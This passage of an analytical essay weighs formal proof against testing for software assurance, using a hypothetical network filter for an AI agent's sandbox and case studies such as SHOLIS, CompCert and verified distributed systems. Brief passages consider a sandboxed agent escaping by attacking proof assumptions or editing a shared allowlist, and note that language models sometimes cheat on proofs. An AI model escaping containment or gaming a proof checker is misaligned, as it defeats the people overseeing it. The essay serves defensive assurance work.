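The proof has removed about 71% of her doubt, which falls from 0.5 to 0.144. It would remove the same share of any other starting doubt. An owner who was already 90% confident would gain only about seven percentage points, ending at about 97%.

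Whether the parts of the argument are independent makes little difference to the owner's confidence here. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a framework for structured arguments about safety, recommends multiplying confidence in the parts when they are independent. When they may not be, one can safely add the doubts instead. The owner's doubts add up to 0.31, which would put her confidence at 0.845 instead of 0.856. Bloomfield and Rushby have since proposed another method for such calculations in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the framework to an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks, partly to find out which doubts about the argument matter most.

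The return to 0.5 is a bigger simplification. A proof against a slightly wrong specification still excludes many bugs, so the owner might reasonably stay above 0.5. Other people found flaws in some of Rushby's own specifications, but none of the flaws invalidated the theorem he had claimed. But if the programmer and whoever wrote the specification misunderstood the same thing, a flaw in the specification is evidence that the code is wrong too, and the owner should go below 0.5.

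### Adding tests to the proof

To combine the proof with tests, the owner needs a prior for q, the failure rate of an imperfect sandbox. Strigini and Povyakalo show that a uniform prior is less cautious than it looks. If the owner puts half her belief on perfection and spreads the other half evenly over all possible failure rates, 10,000 clean tests make her 99.99% confident of a million uses without failure. Nearly all those failure rates would have produced a failure in 10,000 tests, so she becomes almost certain that the sandbox is perfect. With a uniform prior alone, which gives perfection zero probability, she would be only about 1% confident after the same tests.

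Strigini and Povyakalo avoid this dependence on the prior with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only p and assumes the distribution of failure rates that gives the worst final answer. They prove that this distribution puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate. The tests would have exposed a very high rate, and a very low one would do little harm in use, so the worst rate lies in between, low enough to pass the tests but high enough to cause a failure later.

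After k clean tests, the chance of m clean uses is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(k+m)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^k],

and the guaranteed figure is the lowest value this can take for any q.

With a million tests, a million uses and p = 0.5, the expression becomes (1 + x²)/(1 + x), where x is (1 − q)^1,000,000, the chance that an imperfect sandbox passes every test. The expression equals 1 when x is 0 or 1, and its lowest value is 0.828, when x is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The least favourable failure rate is therefore about 0.9 in a million. With no tests, the least favourable assumption is that an imperfect sandbox fails every time, so the bound is p.

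| Evidence | Probability of perfection before tests | Least favourable failure rate | Lower bound on a clean million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.5 | every use | 0.50 |
| 10,000 clean tests | 0.5 | 5.3 in a million | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 clean tests | 0.5 | 0.9 in a million | 0.83 |
| Proof alone | 0.856 | every use | 0.86 |
| Proof and 1,000,000 clean tests | 0.856 | 0.7 in a million | 0.96 |

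Ten thousand tests add almost nothing to the guaranteed figure, and a million tests do nearly as well as the proof. Nineteen million tests without a failure would guarantee about 0.99 without a proof, which is more than the proof and a million tests guarantee together.

But the table treats the tests more leniently than the proof. It discounts the proof for a wrong specification and for false assumptions, but it doesn't discount the tests for differing from real use or for failures the tester misses. That is roughly fair if she sends requests through the finished sandbox and records where the connections go.

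If she instead tests only the filter, against the specification used in the proof, the tests rely on the same specification and assumptions as the proof, which hold with probability 0.72. Weighting 0.83 by 0.72 and 0.50 by 0.28 gives her roughly 0.74 for the tests by themselves. Adding them to the proof leaves her at about 0.86, because the proof has already established the result if the specification and assumptions hold, and neither method can detect the mistake if they don't. Almost all of the rise from 0.86 to 0.96 comes from testing what the proof assumed.

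The balance also shifts with the number of uses. For a trillion uses, a million clean tests leave the guaranteed figure at about 0.50 without a proof and 0.86 with one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) report in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that, in the worst case, even infinitely many clean tests do not raise confidence in perfection itself, because a tiny failure rate would explain the record equally well. They therefore suggest settling for "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so small that nobody would expect a failure in the system's lifetime.

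An owner can build confidence in stages rather than justify a trillion uses on the first day, but only if somebody would notice a failure. Rushby and colleagues describe how this might work for a type of aircraft. A thousand test flights cannot support a claim about the hundred million or more flights that the type may eventually make, but they may support a claim about six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six. For the sandbox, after one period without a failure, the chance that the next equally long period is also free of failures is guaranteed to be at least 0.96 with the proof and 0.83 without it. These figures are the same whether the period is a thousand uses or a billion.

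A single failure shows that the sandbox is imperfect. An assessor who has stated only p must then allow that it may fail almost every time, so the guaranteed figure drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this harshness by arguing that when a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers do withdraw it and restart the argument with the repaired version.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how an assessor can keep a useful bound after a failure by also stating the probabilities of several ranges of failure rates. In one of their cases, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 tests without a failure to support a claim. A more cautious assessor, who states only the probabilities that the same prior gives to three ranges and assumes the worst within each, needs 46,861. Both figures depend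 on the tests being independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect.

### When an adversary chooses the inputs

Strigini and Povyakalo point out that perfection, unlike a failure rate, does not depend on how often each input occurs. A claim about perfection therefore carries over to any new use with the same range of inputs.

Against an adversary, the million clean tests add no assurance in the worst case, because the fault could be one that ordinary requests practically never trigger. The figure for a million tests drops from 0.83 to 0.50, and the figure for the proof and tests together drops from 0.96 to 0.86. The proof alone stays at 0.86, so it is the only check in this table that still improves on no check.

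The owner probably shouldn't keep 0.86 either, because her 0.9 for the assumptions described a sandbox in ordinary use. Rushby mentions that penetration testers, who attack a system with permission, target the assumptions of a formal verification because these are the most attractive points of attack. If a capable agent in the sandbox does the same and lowers the chance that the assumptions hold from 0.9 to 0.5, the proof raises her confidence from 0.5 to only about 0.70. She would presumably start below 0.5 too.

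### A second line of defence

The probability of perfection is especially useful when a system has two separate defences. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, start from the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel's software is too complex for anyone to call it perfect, but the backup is much simpler, so one could plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

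Two ordinary programs tend to fail on the same inputs, so an assessor can't simply multiply their failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby use the failure rate of the complex channel, pA, and the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, pB. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. They pessimistically assume that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does. The chance of a system failure on a given demand is then at most the chance that the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect, which is

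pA × pB.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because imperfection is a property of the whole program. Knowing that the backup has a fault somewhere doesn't help anyone predict whether the main channel will fail on this particular demand.

The bound applies when either channel alone can make the system safe, the two share almost no machinery, and demands arise as they do in normal operation. It also treats pA and pB as known. In practice, an assessor who sees the main channel fail may start to doubt the requirements, and therefore the backup too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assign a probability C to faults common to both channels, and assume that such a fault always makes the system fail. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

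They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. Improving pA and pB to 1 in 10,000 each would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. They admit they know little about what probabilities of imperfection assessors would arrive at in practice, because the idea is new. They also explain that "has a valid proof" cannot replace "is perfect" in the derivation, because a program with a valid proof can still fail if the specification is flawed.

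Two defences can fail together, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying to London in 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer was generating the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby regard this as essentially a common-cause failure.

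For the sandbox, a second channel could be a firewall that checks every connection as it leaves the machine. Suppose the firewall wrongly allows 1 in 1,000 connections to unlisted hosts, and the filter without a proof has a 0.5 probability of imperfection. The bound for one such connection attempt is then 5 in 10,000. With the proof, it is about 1.4 in 10,000. But if the filter and the firewall read the same list, and there is a 1% chance that the agent can edit it, the bound is about 1% with or without the proof. If an adversary knows how to get past the firewall, pA equals 1 and the owner relies on the filter alone.

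### Does a proof need readers?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs of programs would never play the role in software engineering that proofs play in mathematics. A mathematical theorem earns trust as other mathematicians come to understand and believe it, which they estimated happens to "only a tiny fraction" of published theorems (quoted in Koenig, *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, 2014). Proofs about programs are less suited to this process. They also pointed out that programs keep changing and that specifications of real software are complex.

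Leslie Lamport, who replied to the paper at the time, looks back on the dispute in *Letter to the Editor*. He grants that the paper made some excellent observations but thinks it reached wrong conclusions about program verification. He thinks it presented a choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect far too much of it, and he concedes that there were quite a few such enthusiasts.

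The argument mostly no longer applies to the deduction itself, because a proof checker can replace the readers there. In the filter example, the deduction accounts for only the 1% doubt about soundness. The argument still applies to specifications, since only people can judge whether "host" means what it should. If only the author has read the specification, the owner might lower her 0.8 to 0.5, and the proof would then raise her confidence to 0.72 instead of 0.86. Rushby observes that many verification projects share general-purpose theories, such as theories of clocks or of ordinal numbers, so a whole community helps find mistakes in them. A specification written for one sandbox doesn't have that community of users to check it.

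The point about change also still holds, because a proof covers one version of the code. Repeating a proof after every edit was hardly realistic in 1979. At a few dollars per line, it may now be affordable for small programs, but someone still has to decide whether the specification should change too.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when an argument concludes that a risk is extremely small, the chance that the argument is flawed can matter more than the figure it gives. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments has a serious flaw. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 when the argument is flawed, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the stated figure. Once the stated risk is far below the risk from a flawed argument,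 lowering it further shouldn't make anyone feel safer.

A proof seems especially exposed to this because it concludes that failure is impossible. The size of the effect depends on how often proofs are wrong, which nobody has measured well. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects the available evidence and calls it anecdotal. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal of reviews of mathematical papers, reportedly said that most new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. A mathematician whom Sandberg consulted put the share of papers with such flaws at far below 1%. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's mistakes for his collected works, and reportedly all but one of the theorems survived without major changes.

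*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* concludes from cases like Hilbert's that flawed proofs usually have true conclusions. This is more reassuring for mathematics than for software. Mathematicians try to prove statements they already have good reason to believe, whereas new programs usually contain bugs, so the claim that a program is correct starts out much less plausible. The anecdotes also all concern proofs that people wrote and checked by eye. With a machine-checked proof, the risk of error lies mostly in the specification and the assumptions, and there are even fewer figures on how often those are wrong.

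The objection is sound, but the probability of perfection already accounts for it. The owner allowed for failure in her figure of 0.144, which is the chance that the argument has a flaw multiplied by the chance that the sandbox is imperfect if the argument is flawed. The objection doesn't favour testing over proof either. Nineteen million clean tests put the filter's failure rate below 1.6 in 10 million, but a 5% chance that the tests don't resemble real use would matter far more than that bound.

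A second argument that fails for different reasons lowers the limit, as a backup channel does, until most of the remaining doubt comes from flaws the two arguments share. Some regulators set such a limit in advance. Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly won't accept a claim that any system's failure probability is below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, however good the case for it. The owner's doubt, at 14%, is still far above that.

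## Projects that used proof alongside testing and review

Ideally, the sandbox's owner could replace her illustrative probabilities with results from an experiment in which two equally good teams built the same sandbox, one with a proof and one without, and somebody counted the requests that escaped from each. But companies rarely pay for the same system twice, so most available studies follow a single project and count the faults its developers found. These counts are only indirect evidence about assurance, because a method that finds many faults may also leave many behind.

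### SHOLIS

*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) gives perhaps the most detailed record of such a project. It describes the development of SHOLIS, a system for British naval ships that compares sensor readings with the safe limits for helicopter take-off and landing and raises an alarm when conditions exceed them. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Praxis Critical Systems, which wrote the software. A British defence standard required formal methods for software this critical, so the team wrote much of the specification in the Z notation and the code in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada with its own proof tools.

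The team's engineers wrote about 150 proofs about the specification, for example that an operation has a possible outcome whenever its stated conditions hold. These were careful arguments on paper, made with some help from software but not confirmed by a proof checker. For the code, the SPARK tools generated about 9,000 conditions to prove and proved 6,800 of them automatically. Engineers proved nearly all the others with an interactive proof checker. Almost two thirds of the conditions concerned run-time errors such as overflow or division by zero.

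The project took 19 person-years, and the team recorded 330 faults that could have reached the finished system. *Fault Breakdown* gives each phase's share of the faults and effort. The last column of the table below is calculated from these shares and the totals, and its values are rough for the smallest phases.

| Phase, roughly in order | Share of faults | Share of effort | Faults per person-year |
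|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% | 111 |
| Unit tests (individual pieces of code) | 15.75% | 25% | 11 |
| Integration tests | 1.25% | 1% | 22 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 20 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 39 |
| Acceptance tests | 1.25% | 1.5% | 14 |

The two kinds of proof together took 7% of the effort and found about 21% of the faults, while the four kinds of testing took 37% and found about 40%. Designers and programmers found most of the rest while doing other work.

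Some of these differences come from the order of the phases. The Z proofs were the first checking phase, when many faults remained. The code proofs mostly came after a lot of unit testing, but found faults almost twice as fast as the unit tests did. King and colleagues also examined a few of the faults that unit tests had found, and confirmed that code proofs would have exposed them too.

One comparison avoids the problem of order because both groups worked on the same specification over the same period. While two engineers worked on the Z proofs, a separate team at Praxis analysed the specification to write about 300 pages of system tests. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. Both the development team and the separate team had already formally reviewed the document and missed all of these faults. This is good evidence for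 adding proof to informal methods, but weaker evidence for replacing them, since the test writers were also producing tests, whereas the provers' main task was to look for faults.

The engineers who wrote the proofs seem to have found more partly because they had to understand the specification better. King and colleagues classify 32 faults found through proofs about when operations are possible. In 22 of them, the specification contradicted itself, missed a case or left out information about earlier steps. In the other ten, the calculated conditions were correct, but the specification asked for the wrong behaviour or failed to say what should happen to some variable. The engineers noticed these ten because they couldn't construct a proof without working out exactly what the text meant. If a language model had written the proofs, these ten faults might have gone unnoticed. An owner who buys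 a cheap AI-written proof of her filter may therefore miss part of the benefit that the SHOLIS team got from writing its own proofs.

Testing also found faults that proof would have missed. The faults found in system validation often came from the requirements or from a mistake in translating them into Z. Unit tests exposed faults in two small but critical calculations, which proof would have missed because SPARK's model of arithmetic couldn't handle rounding errors precisely. The team also found a bug in the compiler's optimiser and switched it off. The code proofs revealed a path through the program that broke a condition the safety argument relied on. Once the developer understood it, he could put the system into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons.

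King and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one commercial project, that 330 faults are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that nobody had seriously analysed how severe the faults from each phase were. A proof phase that found many trivial faults would therefore look more effective in the table than it was. The paper also appeared before the navy had finished evaluating SHOLIS, so it can't show how many faults remained once the system was in use.

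Readers have drawn different lessons from the same figures. *SHOLIS Analysis* credits testing with finding most of the bugs, but this is true only if one includes the bugs programmers found while designing, writing and informally testing the code. On a system-safety mailing list, David Mentré argued that the figures favour a mix of proof and testing, with proof most useful for the specification. Ladkin (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, replied that the project was by then about fifteen years old and that people had since learned to use formal techniques more effectively. Both arguments are reasonable. Better tools would mainly speed up the code proofs and wouldn't help much with requirements that were wrong from the start.

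### Proof of code that others had already checked

Huang and colleagues describe how independent companies and units checked the software of the main protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The analysts started from code that had already been written. They translated the English specifications into mathematical ones, then used a set of tools called MALPAS to compare the code with these, beginning with procedures that call no others and working upwards. The team grew from 15 people to 95 over four and a half years.

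They raised about 2,000 comments. About 40% of these led to minor changes to the specification or to further checks, and none revealed a major problem. That is roughly three small changes or checks per person-year, compared with 111 faults per person-year for the Z proofs at SHOLIS.

At Sizewell B, proof was added to informal methods that had apparently already removed the worst faults. The work was still useful, because a thorough search that finds nothing serious gives people more reason to trust the software, and for a reactor that may be worth a lot of money. The survey gives no figures from which to calculate how much more reason they have.

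Proof added more in other projects. Huang and colleagues report that the teams behind Microsoft's Hyper-V, Amazon's encryption library s2n and the conference system CoCon found design defects or subtle bugs that their usual quality checks had missed. Formal analysis of the software for Lockheed Martin's C130J aircraft immediately found errors that might otherwise have emerged only after very extensive testing, such as variables that receive an initial value only under some conditions.

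Teams on four projects also claimed that formal verification had measurably reduced their costs. The projects were the C130J, the flight control software of the Eurofighter Typhoon, a Dutch tunnel control system, and iFACTS, which helps British air-traffic controllers predict conflicts between aircraft. If the claims are right, a company that pays for proof doesn't necessarily have less to spend on testing. Proof could plausibly save money by finding faults early. At SHOLIS, the faults found through the Z proofs were cheap to repair because only the specification had to change, whereas a fault found later in testing may require changes to the code and the tests as well. But Huang and colleagues report the teams' claims without giving amounts, and each team would have had to estimate what its project would have cost without verification.

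### The same tests on verified and unverified compilers

Testers have run the same tools on finished compilers built with and without proof, which allows a comparison that SHOLIS and Sizewell B don't. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the programs they translate. GCC and LLVM are widely used compilers without such a proof.

Huang and colleagues cite results from two testing tools. Csmith, which generates random C programs and compares the results from different compilers, found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM. It found none in the verified parts of CompCert in six years of processor time. The other tool, Orion, found 147 bugs in GCC and LLVM and none in CompCert.

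This is some of the best evidence for proof in place of ordinary testing, because it concerns the faults left in a finished product. GCC and LLVM have large test suites and far more users than CompCert, yet Csmith and Orion still found bugs in both. But programs compiled with CompCert run 10–20% slower than those compiled with GCC with its optimisations turned on. Optimisations are a common source of compiler bugs, so some of CompCert's advantage may come from attempting fewer of them. The comparison also covers only what the proof covers. CompCert still relies on an unverified assembler and linker to turn its output into a runnable program.

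### Formal tools as bug finders

More recent studies use formal tools mainly to look for bugs. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) present a tool in which coding agents read a system's code, documents and bug reports, then write a model of the system and a list of conditions it should always satisfy. A model checker looks for violations, and the tool tries to reproduce each one in the real code. Members of the team had spent months writing such models for two earlier systems.

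Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 open-source systems, including the databases MongoDB and ScyllaDB, and found 249 bugs. They had reported 89 of these to the developers, who had so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24. The team reports no false positives, since it reproduced every bug in the code. Reproducing a behaviour shows that it can happen, but only the developers can say whether they intended it.

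Under the textbook version of MongoDB's protocol, a group of servers may report an entry as committed only when most of them hold it in durable storage. For speed, MongoDB can be set to report it once most servers hold it in memory. An agent that applied the textbook condition would have reported the developers' deliberate choice as a bug. Specula found that choice in the project's revision history and used a weaker condition instead. An agent that infers conditions from existing code can also make the opposite mistake and accept a bug as intended.

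Specula uses model checking rather than proof. It searches a simplified model, sometimes only to a fixed depth, so finding no errors gives less assurance than a completed proof about the code would. The study is mainly evidence about adding a formal method to informal ones, since the systems include mature databases that already had tests and many users. How much the formal models contributed depends on what the same agents would have found in the same time by writing tests.

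*Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) evaluates unit proofs, a technique between testing and proof. A unit proof checks one small part of a program for memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list. It covers many inputs at once but follows loops only up to a chosen number of repetitions. When the researchers put known defects back into code, unit proofs exposed about 75% of those they attempted, along with 19 defects the researchers weren't looking for. The researchers conclude that the method is cost-effective at about 1,200 lines a day. The 19 new defects are a good reason to add unit proofs to existing checks. But unit proofs missed about a quarter of the known defects attempted, so a buyer shouldn't assume that something called a proof covers every case.

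Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes why he moved from formal methods to fuzzing. He worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015, including a tool for proving that threads running on a graphics processor don't interfere with each other's data. He began experimenting with fuzzing around 2014 and found that it "just works". It exposed real bugs in projects of millions of lines, and developers quickly confirmed and fixed them. Google later bought the company he had founded to test graphics compilers.

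He attributes the limited impact of formal methods to scale. Detailed proofs took too long to write by hand, and systems had too many possible states for automatic tools to check. Real programming languages needed far more supporting software than research tools provided, and few people knew how to use the methods. Proofs could also be fragile. At Amazon Web Services, code that had passed a verifier sometimes failed it after a small, seemingly unrelated edit, and engineers working on a verified authorisation engine reported that this had delayed releases.

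Until recently, a team with a large existing program could fuzz all of it or prove something about a small part. In Donaldson's experience, fuzzing usually found more bugs. He doesn't claim that fuzzing gives more assurance, and he points out that the number of bugs it finds depends partly on how unreliable the program was and whether others had already fuzzed it. The same caution applies to Specula's 249 bugs and to the figures from SHOLIS.

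He has also become more optimistic about proof. He considers the language models of late 2025 a large step forward in writing formal proofs, and he now works on a project to build verified software for running such models. If he is right, his reasons for preferring fuzzing apply less to new projects than to those he worked on before 2015.

### Writing a specification without proving it

A team can also write a formal specification without proving anything about it, as Praxis did on most of its earlier projects that used Z. King and colleagues cite Pfleeger and Hatton's (1997) independent analysis of CDIS, an air-traffic information system, as evidence that a formal specification leads to simpler code that is easier to understand, and so to maintain. The CDIS developers did very little proof, so proof can't explain much of that benefit. But CDIS was a single project too, and its developers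 might have written simple code anyway.

For *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 users of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for about an hour each. Several participants write the specification first to check that a design makes sense, and one said this helped him understand the code better. Others begin with a working program so that they can test it on real data and persuade colleagues that the project is feasible. One participant derives his specifications by generalising existing tests into theorems.

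The SHOLIS results suggest that proving things about a specification has benefits that writing it doesn't. The provers found the 50 faults in the Z document after the team had written it and two groups had reviewed it. Similarly, the filter's owner might not notice that two of her rules contradict each other until she tries to prove something from them.

Informal methods can also find mistakes in the specification, and Mugnier and colleagues conclude that testing and code review are among the few opportunities to do so. One participant gave the example of a function that applies a discount to a price, where the specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A verifier would accept a function that doubled the price, but a single ordinary test would show that something was wrong. Reviewing verified code takes more work than usual, however, because reviewers have to read the specification,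 the program and sometimes the code that Dafny generates from it.

Mugnier and colleagues' interviews support using formal and informal methods together, but they can't show how much assurance either adds. The researchers recruited participants through Dafny's maintainers, personal contacts and recommendations from other participants, and none was a complete beginner. The researchers also study verification, and they acknowledge that participants' accounts of their experiences may not match what happened.

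Specifications written by language models need the same checks. One option is property-based testing, the kind of automatic testing that Chin and Pearce used. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026) reports that property-based testing was better at finding problems in such specifications, written in Lean, than symbolic methods, which reason about formulas instead of trying examples. So even an owner who intends to rely on a proof can use tests to check the specification before anyone starts proving.

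### Other explanations for the results

Developers tend to verify simple systems, or to simplify systems so they can verify them. Huang and colleagues observe that systems with complicated internals but simple inputs and outputs seem easiest to verify. Apart from research prototypes, they found no application with a verified graphical interface. Several projects in their survey left out features rather than rely on unverified code. SHOLIS ran as a single process on a single processor, and King and colleagues doubt they could have achieved as much with a heavily distributed system.

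If a simple verified system has few faults, some of the credit belongs to its design. The developers of ExpressOS, a verified operating system for mobile phones, examined 383 publicly listed vulnerabilities and judged that its architecture would prevent 364 of them. The architecture moves many functions out of the kernel and encrypts data before passing it to less trusted services, which would help even without a proof. In a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, the seL4 kernel keeps the components of an autonomous Boeing helicopter from interfering with each other. Dividing the system into components is useful in itself, and the proof adds confidence that the kernel enforces the division. The sandbox's owner could likewise shorten her filter and reject unusual requests without a proof. But if she would make these changes only because a proof required them, it is fair to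 count them as a benefit of the proof.

The people who verify software are also unusual. The four engineers who did the SHOLIS proofs were experienced mathematicians and software engineers who had used formal methods for years. Everyone who worked on EiffelBase 2, a verified library of data structures, had or obtained a doctorate in computer science. Experts like these might also find many faults if they spent the same months reviewing and testing the code. Seven of the project teams in Huang and colleagues' survey thought their methods would be difficult for an average developer. On iFACTS, however, engineers from varied backgrounds learned the notation and tools after a week of formal training, and the team of more than 140 people is less likely to have consisted entirely of exceptional engineers.

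The published record also overrepresents successful projects. Huang and colleagues warn that papers usually report successful verification, and their survey included only systems that had been both verified and put into use, so a company that abandoned its proof after two years could not have appeared in it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 companies attempt a proof, 30 finish, and all 30 are satisfied. A survey of finished projects would find every company satisfied, but an owner starting a proof would have only a 30% chance of finishing it and being satisfied.

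The survey has other gaps. Huang and colleagues identified 65 candidate systems through publications, a questionnaire and recommendations, and kept 32, all from Europe or the United States. They may have missed companies that don't publish their work. For private systems, they often relied on what the developers had written or said. Their sample contains no machine learning or AI software. Most of the information is about the first version of a system, and they found it hard to learn whether later versions were also verified. Only 21 of the 32 systems were confirmed to be still in use or under development.

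None of these studies includes a comparable system that nobody checked, so they don't directly measure how proof compares with using no method. Even GCC and LLVM, the unverified compilers in the CompCert comparison, had been through years of testing and review.

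## How formally verified software has failed

Csmith found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert, but it found some in the rest of the compiler. A report of a bug in verified software is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the fault was. The fault may have been in code that the proof didn't cover, in an assumption the proof made about that code, in the specification, or in one of the tools. Sometimes the documentation listed a proof that nobody had checked. Informal checks could expose each of these failures.

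### Code that the proof didn't cover

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compiled random programs with several compilers and compared the results. Each program had to have only one correct result, which was difficult to ensure because it had to avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour listed in the C standard. Each compiled version printed a checksum of the program's variables. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake, and a majority vote usually showed which. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

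Csmith found six bugs in CompCert's front end, which reads the C source and works out what it means. The code containing them had no proof at the time. In one case the compiled program treated −1 as larger than 1. Partly in response to these bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to the C rules involved. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer make the development version produce wrong code, which was true of no other compiler in the study. This result doesn't cover floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, because Csmith's programs contained none of them.

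A decade later, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed everything that CompCert's proof relies on and the bugs found in CompCert and its modified versions. None of the bugs was in the verified parts. Two were in the front end, and most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands some abstract instructions into real ones and prints the result as text for an assembler. One modified version printed the rare instruction "nand" (not-and) as "and". In CompCert itself, a faulty test in a routine for copying memory produced wrong code on four types of processor, with no warning from any tool.

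Monniaux and Boulmé attribute the bugs to tedious code with many separate cases and to the lack of systematic tests for each case. They add that academics often worry more about the axioms that connect the proof to outside code, where the review found no bugs.

Code written by AI agents has failed in a similar way. Ten agents produced lean-zip, a file compression program, with proofs in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 attempt to break lean-zip. The tester deleted the theorems and documentation, in case an agent that saw them would stop looking early, and gave the code to a Claude agent with a set of testing tools. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and completed 105,823,818 test runs. They found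 no memory fault in the verified code.

They did find a crash in the archive parser, about which nobody had proved anything. An archive records the size of each file inside it, and the parser requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive with a recorded content size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory. The round-trip theorem wouldn't have prevented this even if it had covered the parser, because it applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can write an archive by hand.

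Unverified code needs the same fuzzing and testing as any other code, and testers can use a clear map of the verification boundary to decide where to concentrate. This need not cost much. Yang and colleagues estimated that each bug cost them less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines. A project's existing test suite may not be enough, though. GCC's own suite ran 75% of the compiler's lines, and adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised that figure by less than half a percentage point, but Csmith still found dozens of bugs the suite had missed.

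### False assumptions about the surroundings

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In these distributed systems, several computers keep copies of the same data, which must stay consistent even if some of the computers crash. The researchers read the code, ran the systems with a fuzzer that interfered with the network and the file system, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

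They found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three were in verification tools, and 11 were in the "shim", a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. They found none in the verified protocols.

All 11 shim bugs came from a mismatch between what the shim did and what the verified code required of it. Verdi's server treated the result of one call to the operating system as a client's whole request, and crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Chapar's algorithm requires a reliable network, and its proofs were valid for one, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. After a duplicated update, a client could see the reply to a message but not the message.

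The sandbox's filter could fail in the same way. If a long request arrives in two pieces and the surrounding code passes only the first to the filter, the theorem still holds for that piece, but the filter never checks the rest of the request.

Some false assumptions do no harm until somebody changes the program. The proof of the CompCert compiler relies on a list of the processor registers that each compound instruction overwrites. Monniaux and Boulmé report that several entries were wrong, on three types of processor. These errors apparently never produced wrong code, because the compiler kept nothing important in those registers. But a developer could have added a common optimisation, fully proved it, and still ended up with a compiler that generated wrong code.

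Other assumptions turn out to be true. CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor put no limit on the size of a number in an instruction, because the developers assumed the assembler would reject values that were too large. Csmith twice caused CompCert to output such a value, and the assembler rejected it both times. The same oversight later appeared in another verified compiler, CakeML, and in CompCert's code for a different processor. Monniaux and Boulmé warn that an assembler might not catch every such mistake.

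Testers can expose a false assumption by deliberately breaking it where verified and unverified code meet, for example by splitting, dropping or repeating messages. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for this, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. That figure probably overstates the toolkit's effectiveness, since they built it with those bugs as examples. But the code at these interfaces was typically only a few hundred lines long, so most teams could test and review it thoroughly.

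### Faulty tools

Two of the tool bugs in the study could make IronFleet's verification framework accept incorrect programs. One occurred with incompatible libraries, and the other when the operating system sent the framework an interrupting signal.

Proof checkers have bugs too. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the prover behind CompCert. One bug let users prove a false statement using a data type with more than 255 alternatives. For such a bug to matter in CompCert, a developer would have to trigger it by accident while proving a wrong optimisation, and the optimisation would then have to get past review and testing. Monniaux and Boulmé consider this highly unlikely, which agrees with the low rank Rushby gave to unsound provers. They assume that nobody is trying to exploit the checker, so their argument is weaker for proofs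 by language models, which sometimes try to cheat.

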